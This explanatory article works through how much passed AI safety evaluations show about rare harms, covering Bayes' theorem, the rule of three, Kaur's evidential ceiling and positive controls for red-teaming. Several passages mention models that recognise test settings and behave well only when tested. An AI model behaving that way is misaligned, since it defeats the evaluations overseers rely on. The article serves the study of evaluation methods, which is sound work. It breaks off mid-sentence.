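# What passed AI safety evaluations show about rare harms, and how the answer depends on base rates and independence

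## What does it mean for a passed evaluation to confirm that a model is safe?

A safety evaluation is a set of tests of whether an AI model does something harmful, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent or deleting a user's files without permission. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations broadly, as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment (when real users get access). Many evaluations are either benchmarks, which give every model the same fixed set of tasks, or red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that cause bad behaviour.

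Developers publish results of both kinds, and when the tests turn up no harm, they tend to cite this as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. It is evidence, but its strength depends on a few probabilities that a report of "no harmful outputs" leaves out.

### Trials, harms and harm rates

A trial is whatever the evaluator counts as one test. On a benchmark, that is usually one prompt (the input the model responds to) or one sampled response. The two differ because language models pick their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce many different responses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that many prompts have a small but non-zero probability, often below 1%, of producing the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses can still yield usable instructions if somebody sends it often enough.

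The choice of unit changes what a result means. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with the model card (the developer's published description) of Anthropic's Claude 2. Anthropic gave the model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts, or about 1.2%, produced at least one response worse than a fixed refusal. But users receive responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. In red-teaming, the wrong unit can distort the count much more. If an expert sends a hundred probes, shaping each one by the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial because they form a single connected campaign.

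In an evaluation, a harm is an output that the scoring rule marks as harmful. The harm rate is the probability that one use of a given model, under stated conditions and a stated scoring rule, produces such an output. Kaur points out that a stricter grader or a better method of drawing out the behaviour raises the rate without any change to the model. The effect can be large. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common memory fault in software) in one benchmark. When other researchers built better supporting software around the same model, it exploited 71% on a single attempt. That test measured capability, but better supporting software can also change a harm rate.

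A clean result is an evaluation of *n* trials in which the evaluator observed no harm. It confirms that the model is safe to the extent that it supports a claim about the harm rate.

### Why a harm can be absent from the tests and common in use

If every use of a model has the same probability *p* of causing harm, and the uses do not influence one another, the probability of at least one harm in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a harm that occurs on average once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have a 9.5% chance of revealing it at least once. Running 10,000 tests raises that chance to 63%, so even the larger evaluation would miss the harm more than a third of the time. If the deployed model is used 1,000,000 times a day, the harm will occur about 100 times a day, and a day without it is extremely unlikely.

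The model is the same in testing and deployment, but it is used far more often in deployment. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Larger tests narrow this gap but don't close it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examines a method in which a new model continues conversations sampled from past traffic. It acknowledges that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance that the simulation would catch it is about 9.5%.

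### Two quantities called the base rate

Suppose a model has completed 10,000 trials without causing harm and will be used 1,000,000 times a day. We can compare just two possible harm rates, which keeps the arithmetic simple and is enough to show how the inference works. Under the acceptable hypothesis, the model causes harm once in 1,000,000 uses, or about once a day. Under the unsafe hypothesis, it causes harm once in 10,000 uses, or about 100 times a day. Real harm rates can take other values, and whether one harm a day is acceptable depends on the harm.

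The inference needs two inputs besides the test result, and people call both the "base rate". One is the harm rate of an unsafe model, meaning the fraction of its uses that cause harm, here 1 in 10,000. The other is the probability, before testing, that this model is unsafe (the prior probability). The evaluator might base this prior on how earlier models turned out, on knowledge of how the developer trained this one, or on little more than judgement.

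This difference matches Rudolf Carnap's distinction between statistical probability, which is a long-run relative frequency, and epistemic probability, which is the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the rate of lung cancer in a population as an example of statistical probability. A harm rate is also a statistical probability, while the prior probability that a model is unsafe is epistemic.

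### Bayes' theorem and the first solution

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use in odds form, which Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts as prior odds times likelihood ratio equals posterior odds. Odds are one probability divided by another, so that a 75% chance against a 25% chance makes odds of 3 to 1. For a clean result, with the vertical bar read as "given", the rule is:

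P(acceptable | clean) / P(unsafe | clean) = [P(acceptable) / P(unsafe)] × [P(clean | acceptable) / P(clean | unsafe)]

The last bracket is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if the model is acceptable, divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. A ratio above 1 favours safety, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds where they were. (Kaur divides the other way round, so in her paper small numbers favour safety.)

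In the example, an acceptable model passes each trial with probability 0.999999, so it passes all 10,000 with probability 0.999999^10,000, or 0.990. An unsafe model passes each trial with probability 0.9999, so it passes all 10,000 with probability 0.368. The likelihood ratio is 0.990 / 0.368, or 2.69. If the evaluator began with even odds, the odds that the model is acceptable are now 2.69 to 1, which is a probability of 2.69 / 3.69, or 73%. There is still a 27% chance that the model is unsafe and will do harm 100 times a day.

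Kaur lists 0.368, or 36.8%, as the "false-certification probability" for this harm rate and number of trials. This is the probability that an unsafe model passes. It is easy to mistake for the probability that a model that has passed is unsafe, which depends on the prior. That probability is 27% if the evaluator initially thought the model was equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and about 4% if the evaluator initially thought only one such model in ten was unsafe.

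Confusing the two base rates does worse damage. Suppose the safety team tells the manager who approves the release that "the base rate for this harm is 1 in 10,000". The team means that an unsafe model does harm once in 10,000 uses, and it has no firm view on whether this model is unsafe. The manager takes the figure as the probability that the model is unsafe, which gives prior odds of 9,999 to 1 that it is safe. The clean result multiplies those odds by 2.69, so the manager concludes that the chance the model is unsafe is about 1 in 27,000. If the manager had started from even odds, the same result would have left a 27% chance that the model is unsafe.

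The manager's mistake also reverses the effect of rarity. If the team had named a rarer harm, the manager would have started from a smaller prior and ended up more confident, even though the tests would have been more likely to miss that harm.

### Making a hypothesis firmer and making it firm

A clean result could confirm that the model is acceptable in either of two senses of "confirm" that Carnap distinguished. *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, by Fitelson, reports the distinction from the 1962 edition of Carnap's *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Confirmation as firmness is how probable a hypothesis is given the evidence, and confirmation as increase in firmness is how much the new evidence has raised that probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation gives a test for each. Evidence makes a hypothesis firm if the hypothesis's probability given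 that evidence is above one half, though some writers require a higher threshold. Evidence makes a hypothesis firmer if it raises the hypothesis's probability. Philosophers have proposed several competing measures of this increase, including the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

Mayo (2013), in *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*, repeats an example of Karl Popper's in which evidence confirms a hypothesis in one of the two senses but not the other. Somebody throws a fair die and tells you only that the number is even. This raises the probability that it is a six from 1/6 to 1/3, so the hypothesis is more probable than before but still probably false. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, since an even number is certain if the die shows a six and has probability 2/5 if it does not. That is nearly the same strength of evidence as 10,000 clean trials in the running example.

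A passed evaluation can therefore raise the probability that a model is safe and still leave it below one half, as the hint does with the six. If the evaluator thought there was a 20% chance that the model was acceptable, the clean result raises this to 40%, so the model is still more likely to be unsafe than safe. With a likelihood ratio of 2.69, any starting probability below about 27% stays below one half. One half is a low bar for release, and to reach 95% the evaluator would have to start at about 88%, so most of the confidence would come from something other than the tests.

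An evaluator can also be confident that a model is safe when the tests contributed nothing to that confidence. Kaur considers a red-team procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against safe and unsafe models alike. When the procedure fails, the model passes, but the likelihood ratio is 1. If the evaluator already believed the model was acceptable with 99% probability, that probability stays at 99%. A report that cites the pass as the reason for this confidence is wrong, because the confidence comes from what the evaluator believed before the test.

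Another reason not to read too much into "firmer" is that one result can raise the probability of hypotheses that exclude each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, antibiotics fail to help a patient, which counts against bacteria and so lends some support to each of several incompatible viral diagnoses. The same can happen in safety evaluations, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. Suppose the evaluator gives 50% to the acceptable hypothesis, 45% to an ordinary unsafe model, and 5% to an unsafe model that recognises tests and always behaves well in them. The clean result raises the acceptable hypothesis to about 70% and lowers the ordinary unsafe one to 23%, but it also raises the probability of the unsafe model that recognises tests from 5% to 7%.

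Carnap's distinction resolves part of a disagreement about the value of evaluations. Barnett and Thiergart argue that failure to elicit a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur defends benchmarks as informative about a specific and computable set of claims. Both can be right about the running example, where the pass made it more probable that the model is safe but left that claim well short of firm. The distinction does not resolve Barnett and Thiergart's second objection, that evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have elicited a model's full capabilities. If they are right, an unsafe model's chance of passing may be well above the 0.368 in the calculation, which would put the true likelihood ratio below 2.69 and closer to 1.

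### Independence, given the harm rate

Raising 0.9999 to the power 10,000 assumed that the trials are conditionally independent, meaning that once the harm rate is given, the outcome of one trial doesn't change the probability of any other. If you knew for certain that a model did harm once in 10,000 uses, watching it pass 500 trials wouldn't change how likely it is to do harm on trial 501.

An evaluator does not know the harm rate, however, so each outcome gives evidence about that rate and changes the probability of harm the evaluator should assign to the next use. If the evaluator again starts with even odds between the two hypotheses, that probability is the average of the two harm rates, about 1 in 20,000. After 10,000 clean trials, the probability that the model is unsafe falls to 27%, and the probability of harm on the next use falls to about 1 in 36,000. If the very first trial had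 instead caused harm, the evaluator would be 99% sure that the model was unsafe, and the probability of harm on the next use would rise to about 1 in 10,100.

Without this connection, we would learn nothing from testing, as Carnap found when he considered a rule that assigns the same probability to every complete description of the world. Fitelson quotes him as saying that adopting the rule would amount to "the principle never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". When the rule is applied to four trials, each either clean or harmful, each of the 16 possible sequences has probability 1/16. After three clean trials, only two sequences remain, one ending in a clean trial and one in a harmful trial, and they are equally probable. The chance that the fourth trial is clean is therefore one half, as it was at the start.

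Carnap repaired the original rule by spreading the probability evenly over what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls structure-descriptions, which record only how many individuals are of each kind. Four trials have five structure-descriptions, from no harms to four. Each gets probability 1/5, divided equally among the sequences that fit it. The all-clean sequence then has probability 1/5 and the sequence with a single harm at the end has 1/20, so three clean trials raise the chance of a clean fourth from 1/2 to 4/5. Under the original rule that chance stays at 1/2, because the rule treats each trial as the toss of a coin already known to be fair.

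So when evaluators call their trials independent, they need to mean independent given the harm rate. This assumption can fail in practice. Kaur notes that benchmark authors write many prompts from a modest number of templates, so a model that handles one prompt well will probably handle others from the same template well too, and 10,000 such prompts carry less information than the calculation assumed.

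## How much does a clean result count as the harm gets rarer?

The likelihood ratio of 2.69 in the running example depends on how often an unsafe model does harm. If an unsafe model did harm once in 1,000 uses, the same 10,000 clean trials would almost rule out an unsafe model. If it did so once in 100,000 uses, they would barely count as evidence of safety.

### From the chance of passing to the likelihood ratio

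A model with harm rate *p* passes *n* conditionally independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is very close to e^(−*np*), where *np* is the average number of harms in *n* trials. An evaluation that finds one harm on average therefore finds none 37% of the time, and one that finds ten on average finds none about once in 22,000 attempts.

With *p*ₐ for the acceptable harm rate and *p*ᵤ for the unsafe one, the likelihood ratio is therefore:

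[(1 − *p*ₐ) / (1 − *p*ᵤ)]ⁿ ≈ e^(*n*(*p*ᵤ − *p*ₐ))

The table keeps the 10,000 trials and the acceptable rate of 1 in 1,000,000, and changes only the unsafe rate.

| Unsafe harm rate | Average harms in 10,000 trials | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "acceptable" after a pass, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 21,900 | 99.995% |
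| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 37% | 2.69 | 73% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.09 | 52% |

The strength of the evidence depends exponentially on the harm rate, so it falls steeply as the harm gets rarer. In the bottom row, the evaluator learns almost nothing from a clean result, even though the unsafe model would do harm about ten times a day at 1,000,000 uses a day.

Extra trials increase the same exponent, so doubling the number of clean trials squares the ratio. For the 1-in-10,000 harm, the ratio is 7.2 after 20,000 clean trials and 19.5 after 30,000. Reaching the top row's ratio of 21,900 would take about 101,000 clean trials for that harm and about 1.1 million for the 1-in-100,000 harm.

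### The rule of three

Instead of comparing two particular harm rates, an evaluator can ask which rates would make a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the threshold, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the threshold is close to 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read a report of no complications. They gave the rule for more than 30 patients. At 30, it gives 10%, while the exact value is 9.5%.

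For 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound is about 1 in 3,300. Both hypothesized rates in the running example are below that, so the bound doesn't help choose between them. A rate at the bound would produce about 300 harms a day. Lowering the bound to the unsafe rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 29,956 clean trials, and lowering it to the acceptable rate would take about 3 million. In general, to bound the average number of harms over a deployment period at one, a developer needs about three times as many clean trials as there will be uses in that period.

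The "95%" describes how the method performs. If a model's harm rate is above the bound, the model had less than a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean the harm rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, showed how large the difference can be with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three puts the upper bound for the new agent at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. Winkler and his co-authors then considered a doctor who expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and was 95% sure beforehand that its risk was below 0.75%. After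 167 patients with no serious reactions, this doctor should be 95% sure the risk is below 0.11%.

The prior that treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely nearly reproduces the rule of three, giving 3/168 instead of 3/167. But it also implies a 50% chance, before any patient has tried the agent, that more than half of patients will react badly, which no radiologist believes. Winkler and colleagues found that other priors commonly used as "noninformative" give quite different bounds, some arbitrarily close to zero.

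They also warned against treating the upper bound as cautious in every later calculation. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. By the rule of three, the test's false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000, which would make her chance of having the disorder 1.8%. Their best estimate of the false-alarm rate was 1 in 14,000, which made her chance 5.3%. Assuming the worst about the test therefore made the alarm look less serious than it was. An AI developer could make the same mistake with a harm detector that has never raised a false alarm, by using the upper bound on its false-alarm rate to dismiss its first alarm.

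Even so, the bound is more informative than "no harmful outputs", and Kaur notes that laboratories already have the numbers needed to report it. Few benchmarks report a similar bound. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass/fail proportions, typically without confidence intervals.

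### Harms too rare to test for

In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied the same arithmetic to software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors, and reached a pessimistic conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would take 114 years. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

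Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but this can still require an impractical amount of testing. In one published experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, the program would meet the one-in-a-billion standard after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that a later international standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends probabilistic testing for its most demanding safety level, yet recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

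Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and testing that input takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 1.32 years. Language models are closer to this exception than to flight control, because a developer can run many copies at once without waiting for real users to send prompts. The developer is limited instead by the time and money each trial takes, including the time to judge the output, which Butler and Finelli noted is often longer than the time to run the program.

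So their conclusion carries over to language models only for sufficiently rare harms. An evaluation of three million short automated trials would be very large but not absurd. But if the harm is a catastrophe that society would tolerate at most once in ten years, then at 1,000,000 uses a day the tolerable rate is once in 3.65 billion uses. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 11 billion clean trials, which is thirty years of traffic.

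### Kaur's ceiling and boundary

Kaur turned this arithmetic into a method for deciding, before an evaluation runs, what a clean result could establish. Her paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and she claims no new mathematics. The method starts from the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can move the odds between elevated and acceptable risk under a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the most reassuring outcome is no harm, so the ceiling on evidence for safety is the likelihood ratio of a clean result, which is 2.69 in the running example. Rescoring or aggregating the results cannot raise the ceiling, because processing them cannot add information about which level of risk produced them.

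If an evaluator wants a clean result to favour safety by a factor *R*, solving the likelihood ratio for *n* gives the number of trials:

*n* ≥ ln *R* / ln[(1 − *p*ₐ) / (1 − *p*ᵤ)] ≈ ln *R* / (*p*ᵤ − *p*ₐ)

Kaur states her threshold as 1/*R* and derives it from prior odds and how serious errors would be. She usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate, because a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. With an unsafe rate of 1%, doubling the odds of safety takes 138 clean prompts, multiplying them by ten takes 458, and multiplying them by a hundred takes 915. Each tenfold drop in the unsafe rate raises all three numbers about tenfold.

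Solving the formula for the harm rate gives the boundary. If evaluators can run only a limited number of trials, then for each *R* there is a lowest harm rate at which a clean result can multiply the odds by that factor. With Kaur's example limit of 100,000 trials, a clean result can double the odds only for harms more common than about 1 in 72,000, and multiply them by ten only for harms more common than about 1 in 22,000. For rarer harms, no set of independent prompts within the limit reaches the target, however varied the prompts are. Kaur concludes that evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks in those categories and rely on other kinds of evidence.

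A stricter grader counts more outputs as harmful, which can move a harm across the boundary, but this helps only if the extra outputs matter. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) collected 9,000 responses per model to 90 safety-related prompts. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a failure rate of 1.3% when he counted only harmful responses, and 7.8% when he also counted failures to refuse and gibberish. By Kaur's formula, the wider definition cuts the trials needed for a factor of ten from about 360 to about 56. But most of the added failures were gibberish, so the shorter test would mostly measure whether the model writes coherently.

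### When one observed harm outweighs a clean result

Kaur also compares a clean result with exactly one harm in the same number of trials. The two are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the unsafe rate is about ln(1/*r*) / (2*n*(1 − *r*)), where *n* is the number of trials and *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate. She calls this the crossing rate. For 520 prompts and an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, it is about 1 in 750. Below that rate, one harm is stronger evidence than a clean result. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean result favours safety by a factor of 1.3, and one harm favours the unsafe hypothesis by a factor of 1.54. As the harm gets rarer still, the first factor falls towards 1 and the second rises towards 2.

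For more common harms, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harm, which Kaur offers as a corrective to people who dismiss benchmarks. In her main example, the unsafe model has a 1% harm rate, and a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single harm (measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio). But both results favour safety in this case. A model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harms in 520 prompts, and a model with half that rate would produce between two and three, so a single harm favours the safer model by a factor of nearly 7. Kaur notes that a single harm favours safety when the unsafe rate is more than twice the crossing rate, the rate at which the two results are equally strong evidence. For 520 prompts, a clean result therefore outweighs a harm that points the other way only when the unsafe rate is between about 1 in 750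 and 1 in 375.

The unsafe rate in the running example is well below the crossing rate, which is about 1 in 4,300 because the acceptable rate is a hundredth of the unsafe one. A single harm in the 10,000 trials would favour the unsafe hypothesis by a factor of about 37, while no harms would favour the safe hypothesis by a factor of 2.69. A harmful output that evaluators can reproduce also proves that the model can produce it. Kaur argues that clean trials give almost no evidence about whether a model can produce a harmful output when that output is rare.

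### The audit of eight benchmarks

Kaur applied her formulas to eight widely used test suites. The best known, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. If a model does harm once in 1,000 prompts, it has a 59% chance of passing all of AdvBench and a 73% chance of passing StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts. Getting the chance of passing below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the eight suites has. For a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. By the exact version of the rule of three, a clean AdvBench run puts the harm rate below 1 in 174.

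She also calculated statistical power, here the probability that a comparison of two models will detect that one has half the other's harm rate. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the power ranges from 15% to 59%, and is 23% for AdvBench. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model. A suite can therefore be large enough to put a useful limit on one model's harm rate but too small to rank two models.

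These figures depend on each suite's size and on harm rates that Kaur assumed, not on how any model behaved. She acknowledges that the suites also measure different things. XSTest, the smallest, has 250 safe prompts and measures whether a model refuses too often. The largest is the Chinese subset of SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge from which its makers removed questions with highly sensitive keywords. A perfect score on either would not be a clean result in the sense used here, since neither is designed to elicit harm. The audit is best read as a table of what tests of these sizes could show.

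### How far the boundary depends on its assumptions

Kaur's choice of an acceptable rate at half the unsafe rate makes the required evaluations larger. If acceptable models almost never do harm, the gap between the two rates doubles and the required number of trials halves:

| Unsafe harm rate | Trials for a factor of 10, acceptable rate half as high | Trials for a factor of 10, acceptable rate near zero |
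|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 23,025 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 230,258 |

Existing benchmarks are too small for rare harms even if we halve the number of prompts required. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a suite of 2,100 prompts is still about a hundred times too small.

The choice of acceptable rate also matters for a reason Kaur does not discuss. A model with half the unsafe harm rate is still quite likely to produce a harm in a test this long. When the unsafe rate is 1%, 458 clean prompts multiply the odds of safety by ten, but an acceptable model with a rate of 0.5% gets through all of them only 10% of the time. It passes a test long enough for a factor of a hundred only 1% of the time. A developer who required a clean result of this strength would reject nearly every model that met the developer's own definition of acceptable.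 The problem nearly disappears when the acceptable rate is close to zero. In the running example, an acceptable model would pass a test long enough for a factor of ten about 98% of the time. Clean results are therefore good for separating models that do harm from models that almost never do, but not for confirming that a harm rate has halved. To confirm that, an evaluator should allow some harms and compare the counts.

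The boundary also depends on real harm rates, which Kaur does not measure. She took her rates from published estimates, calls them "defensible rather than authoritative", and does not claim that any particular category, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary. Broadwater's measurements lend some support to the upper end of her range. Counting only harmful responses, he found rates of 1.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 5.4% for Gemma 3N E4B, a small model from Google. At those rates, a few hundred independent prompts are informative. But he used prompts that a model should refuse, and his results do not show whether a catastrophic harm occurs once in 10,000 uses or once in 10 million.

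Kaur says she would move her boundary if researchers found a method of drawing out harm for which the required number of trials grows more slowly than 1/*p* as harms get rarer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a method that might do this. It reports that some queries yield a harmful response only after 10,000 or more samples, and it proposes estimating such small probabilities with far fewer samples by steering a model towards the behaviour and using statistical methods for rare events. If the estimates are accurate, a developer could show that a given query is very unlikely to produce harm, without having to sample it millions of times, but would still have to know which queries to examine.

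*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also guides a model towards harmful text, but uses this to prove a lower bound on the probability of harm. Ordinary sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero for models trained to be safe, because no harmful response turns up. A high enough lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is acceptable. Neither method contradicts Kaur's theorem, which covers only independent trials at the model's ordinary harm rate, but they suggest that a harm beyond the theorem's boundary may still be measurable by other kinds of testing.

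### Elicitation rates and positive controls

Kaur gets past the boundary by using procedures that separate safe and unsafe models more sharply. She generalises the likelihood ratio by replacing the two harm rates with two elicitation rates, *q*ᵤ and *q*ₐ, which are the probabilities that a procedure draws out harm from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. After *n* independent repetitions without harm, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − *q*ₐ) / (1 − *q*ᵤ)]ⁿ. A fixed benchmark is the special case where each repetition is one prompt.

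Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 9. In the running example, it would take about 22,000 clean trials to raise the odds as much. A second failed campaign, run from scratch by a different operator, would raise the factor to 81.

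This strength comes from the gap between the two elicitation rates. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, one failure would favour safety by a factor of only 1.5, and five independent failures by 7.6, which is still less than one failure of the campaign with the wider gap. Yet red teams usually report an attack success rate, which measures how often a method works, not how much more often it works on unsafe models than on acceptable ones. Kaur chose all these rates for illustration, not as estimates for any real procedure.

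To find the real rates, an evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to be unsafe in the relevant way. A chemist checks an arsenic test on a sample that contains arsenic, because otherwise a negative result might only mean that the test doesn't work. Similarly, a red team can run its full procedure against the reference model several times and count the successes. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed against them, and that nobody can weigh a clean result without this figure.

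A few runs against the control leave a good deal of uncertainty. If the procedure succeeds in ten runs out of ten, it could still fail against as many as 26% of unsafe models, at 95% confidence. This comes from the calculation behind the rule of three, with success and failure swapped. Taking the elicitation rate to be 100% instead would make the next clean result infinitely strong evidence, which is absurd. If the failure rate is at most 26% and the procedure also succeeds against 10% of acceptable models, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by at least 3.5.

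The procedure's success rate against acceptable models is harder to establish, because measuring it requires a model already known to be acceptable, which is what the evaluation was supposed to determine. Kaur suggests using an upper limit instead. If the evaluator can argue that the procedure succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and no more than 30% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by at least 7.

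The control also has to resemble the unsafe model the evaluator is worried about. Kaur is concerned that the target may recognise tests and behave well in them when the control does not. The measured elicitation rate would then be too high, and the clean result would be weaker evidence than the formula indicates. Rarity creates a similar problem. If a developer trains a control to comply with every dangerous request, almost any campaign will succeed against it, and that success is little evidence that the campaign would catch a model that complies once in 10,000 requests. In the running example, the control should do harm about that rarely under ordinary prompts.

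## Does the verdict depend on how confirmation is measured?

The likelihood ratio of 2.69 is one measure of how strongly 10,000 clean trials support the hypothesis that a model is acceptable. Most other confirmation measures also depend on how much the evaluator trusted the model beforehand, so the same pass can count as substantial evidence by one measure and almost none by another.

### Four measures of the same pass

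Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, list eight measures from the literature, no two of which always rank pieces of evidence in the same order. They then propose another, which they call Z. Four measures matter most here: Z and the three that philosophers use most often. Write *H* for the hypothesis that the model is acceptable and *E* for the clean result:

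- Difference: P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H*)
- Ratio: P(*H* | *E*) / P(*H*)
- Likelihood ratio: P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)
- Z: [P(*H* | *E*) − P(*H*)] / [1 − P(*H*)]

Z is the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If an evaluator goes from 90% to 95% sure that a model is acceptable, half the doubt is gone and Z is 0.5. This formula applies when the evidence raises the probability of *H*. When the evidence lowers it, Crupi and colleagues divide by P(*H*) instead. Some philosophers take the logarithm of the ratio or the likelihood ratio, which makes neutral evidence score 0 and leaves every ranking unchanged.

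The table applies all four to the running example.

| Probability of "acceptable" before the tests | After a pass | Difference | Ratio | Z | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 0.13 | 2.30 | 0.14 | 2.69 |
| 50% | 73% | 0.23 | 1.46 | 0.46 | 2.69 |
| 90% | 96% | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 2.69 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.006 | 1.006 | 0.63 | 2.69 |

The least trusted model gets the most confirmation from the pass when confirmation is measured by the ratio. The most trusted model gets the most when it is measured by Z, and all four get the same amount when it is measured by the likelihood ratio. This leaves room for selective reporting. The developer of the most trusted model could truthfully claim that testing removed 63% of the remaining doubt, or that it raised the probability of safety by 0.6 percentage points. The developer of the least trusted model could claim that testing more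 than doubled the probability that the model is safe, without adding that it is still 77% likely to be unsafe.

### Why the numbers diverge

The measures differ in how they use P(*E*), the probability of a pass before the evaluator knows which kind of model it is. An acceptable model passes with probability 0.990 and an unsafe one with probability 0.368. P(*E*) is the average of these two, weighted by the evaluator's trust. It is 0.43 if the evaluator thinks the model is 10% likely to be acceptable, and 0.984 if the evaluator thinks it is 99% likely. Bayes' theorem lets us rewrite three of the measures:

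- Ratio = 0.990 / P(*E*)
- Z = 1 − 0.368 / P(*E*)
- Likelihood ratio = 0.990 / 0.368

An evaluator who trusts a model expects it to pass, so P(*E*) is close to 0.990 and the ratio is close to 1. A higher P(*E*) also raises Z, which equals 1 − 0.368/P(*E*), but Z can't exceed 0.63 in this example, however much the evaluator trusts the model. The likelihood ratio doesn't include P(*E*), so that column stays constant.

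The difference equals Z times the initial doubt, 1 − P(*H*). A pass removes a large share of the doubt about a trusted model, but there is little doubt to remove. When the model is distrusted, a pass removes only a small share of the doubt. The difference is therefore greatest at an intermediate prior of about 38%, where a pass raises P(*H*) by 24 percentage points.

If the prior is fixed, all four measures increase with the posterior probability. An evaluator who compares two possible test results for one model will therefore rank them the same way with any of the measures. The rankings can differ only when the comparison involves different priors, as it may with two models, two evaluators or two hypotheses about the same model.

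### Arguments that depend on the measure

Such comparisons are common in philosophy. In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation*, Fitelson (1999) surveyed arguments in confirmation theory that rely on one measure without stating it and fail under others. He called this problem measure sensitivity.

One of these arguments concerns irrelevant additions to a hypothesis. Suppose all 10,000 trials used only text, but the developer cites them as support for the claim that the model is acceptable with both text and images. Before the trials, the evaluator thinks the model has a 50% chance of being acceptable with text and that, if it is, it has a 50% chance of being acceptable with images too. The combined claim therefore starts at 25%. The clean result raises it to 36%, so the claim gains support even though the evaluator has learned nothing about whether a model acceptable with text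 is also acceptable with images.

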